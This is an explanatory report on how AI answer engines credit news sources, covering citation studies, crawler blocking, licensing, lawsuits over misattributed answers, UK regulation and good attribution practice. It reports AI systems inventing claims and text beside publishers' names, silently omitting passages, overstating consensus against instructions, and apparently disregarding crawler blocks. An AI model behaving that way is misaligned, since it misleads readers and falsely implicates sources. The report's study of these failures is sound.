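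In a separate test without web search, the chatbots and more advanced models from the same companies answered questions about 2,267 Canadian news stories. They named CBC News as a source 238 times, the Toronto Star 10 times and the Montreal Gazette once. Grok's models produced 95% of all such mentions, so the ranking mostly reflects one company's models.

When they couldn't answer a question, Claude's models referred users to other sources more often than the other models did. The models as a group recommended CBC News most. A recommendation could help an outlet's reputation more than a citation, because it presents the outlet as a good place to go for news.

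The Canadian study did not include ordinary search, so it can't show whether chatbots changed which outlets people see. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared search engines with language models for 1,901 news events in nine countries. For people searching from within a country, only 41.3% of the news that search engines returned was domestic, and the share from language models was 3.6 to 11.6 points lower.

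### The BBC's absence from ChatGPT

IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and examined more than 2,500 links. It found that ChatGPT and Gemini used no BBC sources, while Perplexity used the BBC in 36% of answers. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the right-leaning broadcaster GB News in 3%. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that a single outlet received an average of 34% of each tool's citations to journalism.

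The test was small: Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries, so the 52.5% figure represents 32 overviews. None of the 100 answers linked to the BBC, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. IPPR's headline, that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC, therefore rests on about three answers. The BBC's near-absence is still well supported, because GPT-5 almost never cited it in Suzgun and colleagues' larger test of questions drawn from BBC articles.

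ChatGPT most likely leaves out the BBC because the BBC blocks AI crawlers. OpenAI told City AM, in *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News to keep their content out of ChatGPT's responses. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block, according to Tobitt, and the BBC has threatened Perplexity with legal action. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok 4 cites the BBC more than other models do because it follows such restrictions less strictly.

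When a publisher blocks AI crawlers, its name is more likely to disappear from an answer than the news it reported. In a test by Suzgun and colleagues, most of the models found the right answers through other outlets and cited those instead. A publisher that blocks crawlers to protect its work may therefore lose some recognition to competitors that report the same story.

### What blocking can and cannot do

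A website usually blocks a crawler by naming it in a public file called robots.txt, though the crawler's operator can ignore the instruction. Companies often run separate crawlers for training models and for answering users' questions. In late summer 2025, 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). The crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question was blocked by 6.5%.

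More than 14% of news and politics sites blocked GPTBot. Some news outlets blocked all the popular AI crawlers except that of a company that had licensed their work, so the licence and the blocks together determine which engine can use the outlet.

Blocking can also change the quality of the sources available to engines. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites two studies which found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. An engine that respects these blocks has fewer good sources to choose from, unless it pays for access. Many reputable outlets remain open, though, and the engine can favour them, so its answers won't necessarily cite mostly bad sources.

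Blocking Google-Extended keeps a site's content out of the training of Google's Gemini models but not out of AI Overviews, which draw on Google's search index. This probably helps explain why the BBC appeared in AI Overviews but not in Gemini. Before 2026, a site could leave the overviews only by giving up search traffic.

After an order from Britain's competition regulator, Google introduced a setting that lets sites leave AI Overviews without a penalty in ordinary search, and made it available worldwide on 31 August 2026. Liu tracked thousands of sites that already blocked AI crawlers, assuming they were the most likely to leave. A week after the worldwide release, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 such sites with enough data, and Liu found no sign by mid-November that sites were leaving in large numbers.

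These sites may have disliked AI Overviews less than their blocks suggest. Nearly two-thirds of those that blocked Google-Extended used a service that blocks a list of AI crawlers with one click. Liu also points out that a site that leaves AI Overviews loses the clicks from its citations, while Google uses other sources. A publisher with exclusive reporting might gain more by leaving or threatening to leave.

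### Whether licensing deals buy citations

It is unclear whether licensing deals lead the engines to cite an outlet more often. The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, was the most common source in both ChatGPT and Gemini. Its free website may have helped in both cases, though Google has also signed deals with publishers. Time magazine, which had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity, ranked fifth among the outlets that OpenAI's models cited in Yang's data but did not make Perplexity's top 20.

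Under an agreement reported by Fortune (2023), OpenAI pays the German publisher Axel Springer to use its articles in training and in ChatGPT's answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study that compared ChatGPT's website with its API, the connection that lets other software use the model. On the website, Axel Springer's Welt and Bild received about 13% of references, and Welt was the most cited source. Through the API, the two together received 2%, and Welt ranked 61st and Bild 158th.

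The outlets' popularity and licensing status were the same in both tests, so neither their audience nor the quality of their journalism can explain the gap between the website and the API. OpenAI may have given its partner more prominence on the website, but the website and the API could also use different search methods.

Huang and colleagues collected their main data through APIs, as did Bridgman and Owen, so both teams may have missed how licensing affects what ordinary users see. The effect was probably small in Canada, since no Canadian news organisation had a comparable deal at the time.

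If payment does raise an outlet's visibility, small publishers have the most to lose, because AI companies have little reason to negotiate with each of them. IPPR therefore recommends collective licensing that covers a wide range of publishers.

### AI-written pages among the sources

Engines also cite pages that appear to be AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 26,266 pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

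Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts published before ChatGPT existed. It missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If it missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited, the true proportion would be about 23%. Pangram could also have overcounted, because many people now use AI to polish their own writing, and a detector may not distinguish a polished page from one that AI wrote entirely.

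An AI-generated page can be accurate, and some of these pages were on government websites or in PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers. Others were on little-known health and environment sites. The researchers did not check the pages' accuracy or run the same questions through ordinary search, so the results don't show whether chatbots favour AI-generated pages or cite them only because they have become common. Either way, a sceptical reader who follows a citation may find another AI-generated summary instead of the original work.

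Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, competes directly with Wikipedia. Storyboard18, a marketing news site, reports that the search-marketing company Ahrefs examined ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts and found Grokipedia cited in more than 263,000 of them. English Wikipedia appeared in about 2.9 million, or 11 times as many.

Another marketing firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. The Ahrefs figure is equal to 1.9% of responses, which would be about 0.2% of citations even if each response had ten. That is at least ten times Profound's estimate. The two firms probably used very different sets of questions, so neither figure is a reliable guide to everyday use.

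Grokipedia seems to matter most where other sources are scarce. In a test by the Guardian, ChatGPT cited it nine times, mainly on obscure subjects. Dataconomy reports that one answer repeated claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude cites Grokipedia too. According to Tech Digest, early reviewers found that many Grokipedia entries closely mirrored Wikipedia's. When an engine cites one of those entries, Grokipedia may get the credit for what Wikipedia's volunteers wrote.

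### Whether trust follows citations

If citations build trust, people whose engine often cites the Guardian should come to trust it more than similar people whose engine cites other outlets. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to versions of one engine that cite different outlets for the same facts, then tracking their trust in each outlet for several months. Comparing outlets' citation shares with their trust ratings would not show whether citations build trust, because engines may favour outlets that people already trust.

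Sudden changes in an engine's sources could provide another test of whether citations affect trust. Liu found that, among search pages where Reddit ranked in the top ten, AI Overviews cited it on 51% before 31 August 2026, 43% in the following week and 52% in November. Similar sites that did not block AI crawlers also lost citations, so Google had probably changed how it chose sources. Researchers who had already surveyed users of Google and of another engine could have compared how each group's trust in Reddit changed. A drop of only a few weeks may be too short to affect trust, but a new licensing deal or a block could last for years.

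None of these studies tested whether people trust a source more when AI engines cite it. Huang and colleagues did not study users, and Yang examined which answers people preferred, not what they thought of the outlets. Any effect would probably be smallest for a source like the BBC, which most British readers have known all their lives, and largest for sources they first encounter in an AI answer, such as Grokipedia or a foreign newspaper.

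## Legal claims and rules on misattributed answers

Suppose an answer engine tells users that, according to a local newspaper, a private clinic hid its infection figures. The newspaper reported only that infections there had doubled. The engine also copies two of the newspaper's paragraphs into its answer. The clinic can sue over the damage to its reputation, usually for defamation in Britain or the United States. The newspaper can complain that the engine misused its name, most likely under trademark law, and sue over the copied paragraphs under copyright law.

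The clinic's claim depends on whether the statement is false, and the trademark claim depends on what the newspaper's name leads people to believe. The copyright claim does not depend on whether the answer is accurate. The misinformed reader cannot bring any of these three claims, so any correction readers get is a by-product of someone else's case.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A regional court in Munich decided a case like the clinic's on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house with 12 imprints, together with one of its subsidiaries, asked the court to stop Google from repeating false statements about them in an AI Overview. They sued as the businesses it described, not as its sources.

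The overview appeared in January 2026 in response to a search for the name of the publisher's online shop and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. It began with "Yes" and said that the company was known for dubious business practices. It listed typical tricks, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and advised readers on what to do. Google's system had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source listed in the overview was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

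The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued in court that it was only showing other people's information, so it did not have to act until someone pointed out an obvious breach of the law. Germany's highest civil court had set that rule for ordinary search results in 2018. Google also argued that users could see from the links where the information came from and knew not to trust AI blindly.

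The Munich judges held that the overview was Google's own statement. It answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, instead of listing pages. Above all, it contained claims that were on none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection to the other companies. Only Google could influence the system that produced those claims, so Google was responsible for them.

The judges also found that the 2018 rule did not apply. No search engine can investigate every page it lists, and people could hardly use the web without search engines. But Google can check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can find information without overviews. A 2013 ruling that made Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions once it knew of a problem did not help Google either, because an overview answers a question rather than suggesting one.

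The judges accepted that users could check the links, but held that a reader's ability to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines that people read without turning to the article. The overview made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The judges based this on earlier cases, not on data about users, but it fits the experiments in which few participants inspected an answer's citations.

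The ruling also matters to the sources an engine cites. The judges noted that the publisher could not have sued the linked websites, because they never made the statements. If Google weren't responsible either, the publisher might have had nobody to sue. By this reasoning, the law firm is not liable for accusations that Google attached to its article. But the ruling doesn't give the firm a claim of its own, and readers of the overview may still believe the firm accused the publisher.

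### How far the ruling reaches

Google could be liable even for claims it did not invent. It argued that some of the allegations, such as ignored letters and demands for money customers had already paid, came from customer reviews. The judges held that Google had adopted these claims by putting them in its own words. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to show they were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. An engine that accurately summarises a newspaper's false accusation might therefore be liable too.

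The judges treated the phrase about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects strongly. They gave it less protection because it rested on false factual claims, came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

The publisher lost on two points. The first was the claim that it worked with a certain debt collector. The publisher had not shown that this was false, and the judges did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The second was a statement that appeared in neither overview, though readers might have inferred it. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

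The court granted this interim injunction on sworn statements and documents, without a full trial. Because the publisher had complained, the judges did not decide whether Google must act before anyone complains. They awarded no damages. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google told The Decoder its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no linked page made the most damaging connection. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, the ruling was not yet final and Google said it would appeal.

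### Invented text beside a publisher's name

In the United States, several publishers have turned to the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, over false statements that appear beside their names. They have two main arguments under it. The first is false designation of origin, which means using a name in a way that is likely to make people wrongly think its owner produced, sponsored or approved something. The second is dilution, which means making a famous name less distinctive or harming its reputation. Dilution is closest to the loss of trust that publishers fear, but only owners of famous names can claim it, so a small local newspaper rarely could.

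The publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity in 2024. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) lists two copyright claims and a third, for false designation and dilution, over invented text that Perplexity allegedly attributed to their publications.

Britannica and its dictionary company, Merriam-Webster, made similar arguments in September 2025. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) objects to invented text and undisclosed omissions in Perplexity's answers. In one example, a user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics and then for its exact passages. Perplexity reproduced the sections on quantum mechanics and on fundamental forces, but left out the sections between them, on relativistic mechanics and on conservation laws. Britannica argues that users would mistake the result for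 the complete text. The complaint's trademark section gives no comparable example of invented text.

The argument about omissions fits poorly with Britannica's copyright claim, because a complete copy would resolve the complaint about omissions but strengthen the copyright claim. The argument would also be weaker against an ordinary summary, because readers expect a summary to leave things out, whereas the physics user had asked for exact passages.

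CNN (2026) alleges that Perplexity's products falsely present the two companies as affiliated. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* reports that Britannica and Merriam-Webster have also sued OpenAI over invented text and undisclosed omissions in ChatGPT's answers.

### Perplexity's defence

Perplexity's main reply to trademark claims is that naming a source doesn't suggest a business connection with it. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that the company argued this in its answer to a suit by the New York Times. The argument is strong when the citation is accurate, since newspapers cite one another every day without implying a partnership.

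The defence that readers don't think the Times works with Perplexity is weaker when the Times never made the claim, because readers can still be misled about what it reported. The publishers' difficulty is persuading a court that trademark law forbids this kind of confusion. An invented article under a newspaper's name fits the law more easily than a false sentence with a footnote, because the article seems to come from the newspaper itself.

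Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has also defended its citations publicly, saying the product should "only say what you can cite" and that its links are easy to click. Britannica replies that it receives hardly any visitors from those links, and argues that citations make people less likely to visit a source because they make the answer look reliable. The experiments on citations have not shown that people would visit a source more often without them.

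Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Perplexity blamed users for any copying. The company argued that users' queries produced the disputed answers and that the "user" behaviour was highly unusual and driven by the lawsuits. That defence concerns copyright, but it is also fair to ask whether users' queries cause misattribution. The physics user asked for Britannica by name, so that example doesn't show how often an engine misuses a publisher's name when the user hasn't mentioned it.

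### What American judges have decided

Two New York judges have let similar trademark claims against other AI companies go ahead. Judge McMahon's *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (November 2025) concerns a suit by 14 publishers, including the Guardian and the Toronto Star, against the Canadian company Cohere. The publishers say that when Cohere's Command model isn't retrieving web pages, it often makes up the whole text of an article a user requests. Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* (2025) describes the decision to let the trademark claims proceed as the most novel part of the case.

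A month later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Stein (2025) let part of Ziff Davis's dilution claim against OpenAI proceed. Ziff Davis owns CNET, Mashable and other sites, and says that ChatGPT sometimes inaccurately attributes content to those sites.

At this stage of a case, American judges assume the claimant's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they plausibly support a legal claim, so these rulings don't establish that either company broke the law. The publishers still have to prove what the models produced and that it was likely to confuse people or harm their brands.

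Dow Jones's case against Perplexity has moved slowly. In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss it or move it to California, but the dispute was about which court should hear the case, not the trademark argument (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit*, 2025). In March 2026 the publishers failed to obtain documents on how Perplexity measures its product's performance (Law360, *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*).

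They had more success in April, when a judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user-activity logs (Moreno, 2026, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*). If the logs include the answers people received, they could show how often ordinary users saw invented text beside the Journal's name. The audits could not measure that because journalists and researchers chose the questions.

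### The limits of copyright

Copyright does little to make engines credit their sources, because it protects a writer's wording and not the facts. Judge McMahon wrote that Cohere was free to republish the facts in the publishers' articles. She let their copyright claim over summaries proceed because some allegedly copied whole paragraphs. In one example, Cohere's model, Command, reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. An engine that rewords a newspaper's exclusive report without naming the paper may therefore owe it nothing under copyright law.

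A narrow rule in American law forbids distributing copies of a work if the distributor knows that someone has removed details such as the author's name, and should know that this will help to hide or enable copyright infringement. Judge Stein let Ziff Davis pursue a claim against OpenAI under this rule. But the rule applies only to copies, so it wouldn't help a newspaper whose findings appear in a paraphrase.

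Stein rejected Ziff Davis's separate claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed robots.txt files meant to keep its crawler out. He compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not physically stop anyone. Publishers who want to legally prevent an AI company from crawling their sites therefore need another basis, such as a contract or a regulator's rules.

### Britain's rules for Google

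Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can set rules for Google's search business because it has found that Google holds a powerful and lasting position in search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), its final decision of 3 June, imposes three main duties:

- **Choice:** Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and its other generative AI services without losing their place in ordinary results.
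- **Information:** Google must explain how it uses their content and tell them how users engage with it in AI search features.
- **Attribution:** Google must take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately in those features, and give users a clear way to reach it.

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of these rules. It has until March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages from AI search answers. The rules protect publishers from any country, but only in answers shown to users in Britain.

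Google had announced in March that it was developing an opt-out. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google planned to offer the controls worldwide. The company began doing so at the end of August. Google opposed the attribution duty, arguing that it already had good reason to credit sources, and warned that the CMA's draft could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones.

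The CMA kept the duty but dropped a reference in its draft guidance to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, because it accepted that Google would struggle to identify them. Of everything in the guidance, that reference tied credit most closely to a source's influence on the text. A source cited in an answer may not have influenced what the answer says.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to require prominent attribution or set a minimum standard. The CMA declined to prescribe a design, partly to leave Google free to change its products. It also removed from its draft a reference to measures of factual accuracy, because only Google would have had to disclose them and the CMA had no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. Google must still explain how it checks accuracy.

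For misattributed sources, the most important omission from the UK competition regulator's rules for Google is a right to have errors corrected. The Guardian's owner and Impress, a British press regulator, were among those that asked for a complaints process. The competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), thought this would be too burdensome because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of the several billion websites in its index. That is a good reason not to open the process to every website, but it doesn't rule out a process limited to serious errors.

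The CMA pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Google's answers, and to publishers' right to withdraw the affected pages. Pressing a button may help Google improve its system but doesn't entitle a publisher to a reply or a correction. Withdrawing a page won't always help. In the Los Angeles fires example, Gemini attributed claims to CBC without linking to any CBC page, so there was no obvious page to withdraw. Google told the CMA that page-level opt-outs would not fix such problems because its answers vary from one search to the next.

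The attribution duty also covers only Google's search features, not ChatGPT, Perplexity or the separate Gemini assistant, which had the worst sourcing in the broadcasters' audit.

The CMA may judge whether the duty is working by counting links or gathering evidence about users' trust. Neither would show whether the attribution was accurate, because a faulty citation still counts as a link and can still reassure users.

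The European Commission is also investigating Google's use of online content for AI, but under competition law. The CMA's description of the case doesn't mention attribution. The Munich publisher won under German law. Existing EU laws gave it no remedy, as the court held that data protection law covers only people and that the AI Act offers at most a complaint to a regulator.

### Which remedies would reach readers

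The Munich injunction does the most for future readers because it forbids Google to repeat the false statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had stopped showing the original text before the ruling, but the judges granted the order because the system might produce it again. Later overviews had included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. This was close to a correction, but it reached only people who searched again.

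A publisher that wins a trademark case could receive money, but readers would learn nothing from the payment. Britannica has also asked for an injunction, which could stop Perplexity from showing invented text beside Britannica's name. Perplexity might find it easiest to comply by removing the name and keeping the text. That would help protect Britannica's reputation, but readers would still see the false statement, with one less clue about where to check it.

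Copyright damages and licence fees would also compensate the source without correcting the error. The British opt-out protects a publisher's content from unwanted use, but Google can still answer from other pages. The attribution duty is more useful to readers because an accurate link lets them discover a mistake, but few people follow the link.

People who have already read a false answer are the hardest to reach. A newspaper can correct an article on the page where it appeared, but an answer engine may generate a different answer for the next user, leaving the first with no corrected page to return to. A company that keeps logs of its answers could notify at least its signed-in users after a serious error. Neither the Munich injunction nor the British rules require Google to notify users in this way.

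## What a model should do to keep sources accountable

Courts and regulators mostly deal with misattributed answers after people have read them. An answer engine could prevent many of these disputes by making clear in the answer who is responsible for each claim. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), written with the BBC, describes what such an answer needs.

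### The broadcasters' toolkit

The toolkit grew out of the broadcasters' 2025 audit of AI assistants. It sets out four criteria for an answer about the news: accuracy, enough context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sources that readers can check. It then lists 38 kinds of failure, with examples from the audit. Fourteen concern sourcing, more than any other category.

The toolkit's three authors work for news organisations, two for the BBC and one for the EBU. They want AI companies to use it, and they openly include protecting media brands among its purposes. Most of its standards would suit a scientist or an archivist just as well. The authors' interest matters more where engines have to rank sources, because broadcasters would benefit if AI companies judged sources as they do. The toolkit counts citing a publisher with poor editorial control as a failure, but the authors admit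 that this is a matter of judgement.

The toolkit also has a gap. None of the 38 failures specifically concerns a missed correction or retraction, although outdated information comes close.

Nine behaviours would put the toolkit into practice and fill that gap, though each has a drawback. An engine should name who made each claim, keep quotations exact, separate its own inferences from its sources' claims, link to the original work, give dates, pass on corrections and retractions, include a study's limitations, show disagreement between sources, and indicate when it found no source.

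### Saying who made a claim

When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot answered, without attribution, that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. If Copilot had named the White House and Vondra in its answers, readers would have known who was making each claim.

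An answer also has to distinguish the person who made a claim from the outlet that reported it, as "Vondra told Czech Radio" does. Copilot credited ZDF with a researcher's analysis of the Los Angeles fires, a mistake that the same wording would have prevented.

Naming the source of every claim clutters an answer and sometimes casts doubt on settled facts. "According to NASA, the Moon orbits the Earth" makes a settled fact sound like one agency's view. Engines could therefore name sources only for opinions, disputed claims, new findings and exclusive reporting, and use a plain link for everything else, though someone would still have to decide which facts are settled.

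Text in quotation marks should be the speaker's exact words. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing a "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." A Radio-Canada journalist thought the mistake probably came from news outlets that had reported the remark loosely.

Software can check quotations more easily than almost anything else in an answer. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They asked for a supporting quotation from each article, then used a script to search the text for it. OpenAI's Codex supplied 100 quotations and Anthropic's Claude Code 101, all word for word, while Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

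Exact quotation has drawbacks too. Long quotations expose the AI company to copyright claims, and an accurate quotation can still mislead if the answer leaves out what came before it.

Engines also draw conclusions of their own, which readers may credit to a source. In an answer to the German broadcaster ARD, Gemini wrote that the world needed a drastic and rapid cut in emissions. It attributed this loosely to ARD without linking to any article. A phrase such as "these reports together suggest" would show that a conclusion is the engine's.

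Al Kalbani and colleagues tried a stricter version of this. They told the tools to review the 102 articles and label each statement as a finding, an author's interpretation or an inference drawn across articles. Two experts judged the reviews without knowing which tool had written which, and both found the labels unclear. One gave the reviews 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The researchers partly blame their own prompt, which penalised unsupported statements but didn't reward justified interpretations. They did not test a version without the labels, so it is unknown whether the labels themselves made the reviews worse.

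### Linking to the original, with dates and corrections

An answer should link to whoever did the original work. In an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies. An RTBF journalist objected even though the error favoured RTBF, so the rule does not benefit only the organisations that wrote it.

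The advice to cite original reporting conflicts with another part of the toolkit, which counts a link as a failure if readers can't easily check it, for instance because the page is paywalled or in a foreign language. Original reporting is often behind a paywall while a rewrite is free, so an engine that followed this rule strictly would cite Toronto Life's free article instead of the Toronto Star's report. It would do better to link to both and say which outlet did the reporting.

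Engines can't always open the original. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles in Al Kalbani and colleagues' study without a library login, and 82 after one of the researchers signed in to a university library. Claude Code's count rose from 15 to 79. An engine that has read only another outlet's rewrite should make that clear, as in "the Star reported, according to Toronto Life". Otherwise readers may blame the Star for a mistake in the rewrite.

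An answer engine should date the information it gives, which takes only a few words. In answer to the BBC, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC page for the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. A reader who saw the year would have known to ignore the claim. The engine needs the date of the information and not just of the page, because a page updated yesterday can contain figures from years ago.

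An answer engine has to look for corrections and retractions each time it answers. A newspaper may put a correction at the bottom of the page, where the system that selects passages can miss it, and a journal may publish a retraction as a separate notice. The engine should mention a retraction and include any reason the journal gave, since a retraction doesn't prove the claim false.

### Limits, disagreement and missing evidence

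The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, only 29 of those events had enough data for a judgement. Readers of the answer would conclude that climate change had intensified about 11% of the events, but it had intensified 86% of those that researchers could assess. Summaries of research often overgeneralise, but this one made the finding look much weaker than it was by leaving out how few events could be assessed.

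A short answer can't include every limitation of its sources. The engine has to select the ones that would change what a reader concludes, and it may select the wrong ones.

Showing disagreement also takes some judgement. In one answer to Czech Radio, Copilot drew on a debate between two opposing views but reported only one, when it could have added the other in a sentence. The greater risk is false balance, giving a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one.

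Answer engines may overlook disagreement between sources even when instructed not to. Al Kalbani and colleagues' prompt prohibited claims of consensus that the articles did not demonstrate. All three tools still overstated how far the articles agreed, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus".

An engine that finds nothing should say so, without implying that nothing exists. Perplexity said that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information about why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. "I found no RTP article" would have been accurate. A company whose engine answers this way may lose users to a rival that always gives an answer.

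Answer engines may hedge less when they can search the web. Huang and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search, and 60% rarer in Google's AI Overviews, than in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search. The researchers conclude that search removes hedging but preserves confident language. Their figures only partly support this, because words expressing certainty were also rarer, by about 30% and 50% respectively. Some of the drop in hedging may be justified, since a search can settle a question.

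### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

Recall covers every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A statement counts as supported if a reader would still accept it with "according to the cited pages" in front of it. For precision, a citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts as sound if the sentence's citations together support all of it. For example, if one page links cycling to a healthier heart and another links it to lower cholesterol, both citations are sound for a sentence that makes both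 claims.

Suppose an engine gives the following five-sentence answer to someone who asks whether the regional hospital is safe.

| Sentence in the answer | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Infections at the regional hospital have doubled in two years. | A national news site; a second site that copied it | Both pages support it |
| The hospital says it now tests more patients. | The national news site | Yes |
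| It treats 30,000 patients a year. | The hospital's annual report | Yes |
| Dirty wards caused the rise. | A health ministry page on cleaning | No |
| The local newspaper says the hospital is unsafe. | The national news site | No |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Four of the six citations are sound, so precision is 4 ÷ 6, or about 67%. The engine could raise recall by adding links to every sentence until something supported it, but precision would fall. If it cited only its safest sentences, precision would rise but the rest would have no support.

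Neither measure shows whether an answer is true or credits the right people. The sentence about infections passes even though both links lead to rewrites and the answer never mentions that the local newspaper obtained the records. If the newspaper had miscounted, the sentence would be false and would still pass.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) includes a measure called citation thoroughness, which comes closer to testing whether sources get credit. It is the share of all possible accurate citations that an answer includes. In the paper's example, sources supported statements in ten cases, and the answer gave four of those citations, so thoroughness is 40%. Leaving out a newspaper that supports a sentence lowers this score, but recall can stay at 100%.

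Answer engines leave sources out. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a study of roughly 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap between the pages models apparently visited and the pages they cited.

### The hospital answer rewritten

Suppose the local newspaper's report came out in March 2026 and counted 20 infections two years earlier and 40 in the latest year. An answer that shows who is responsible for each claim might read:

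> The local newspaper reported in March 2026, based on hospital records, that infections at the regional hospital had risen from 20 to 40 in two years (link to the report). The hospital told a national news site that it now tests more patients (link to the site). More testing could explain part of the rise, but that is my inference. I found nothing that identifies the cause or shows the hospital to be unsafe.

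The newspaper now gets credit for its reporting without being blamed for a verdict it never gave. The counts let readers see that the numbers are small. The answer no longer includes the claim about dirty wards, because no source supported it, or the figure of 30,000 patients, because it had little to do with the question.

Readers can also tell who is responsible for a mistake. An error in the count comes from the newspaper or the hospital's records, and an error in the point about testing comes from the engine.

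### What checks of citations have found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and had human judges check the citations. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The engines whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the lowest precision. The researchers suggest that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but added irrelevant material to the answers. This pattern comes from four early products and may not hold for current ones.

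Software now does much of the citation checking. Onweller and colleagues used a program that splits an answer into sentences, downloads the cited pages and has a language model judge whether each page supports its sentence. Each step can go wrong. The program assumes that a link at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it, so a link meant for one sentence can count as several failures. Some pages block automated visits or change later. The researchers compared the model's verdicts with human judgement in only 50 to 100 cases.

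Asking an engine the same question again can also produce different sources. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticises earlier work on citation quality for ignoring this, since one answer may not be representative of the engine.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They could check 12,175 statements in the AI Overviews against a cited page. A program judged 47.1% of these statements supported, but it was stricter than human judges, so they corrected the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 69%. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

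Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation at all. Counting those as unsupported, as recall does, brings the share down to about 40%.

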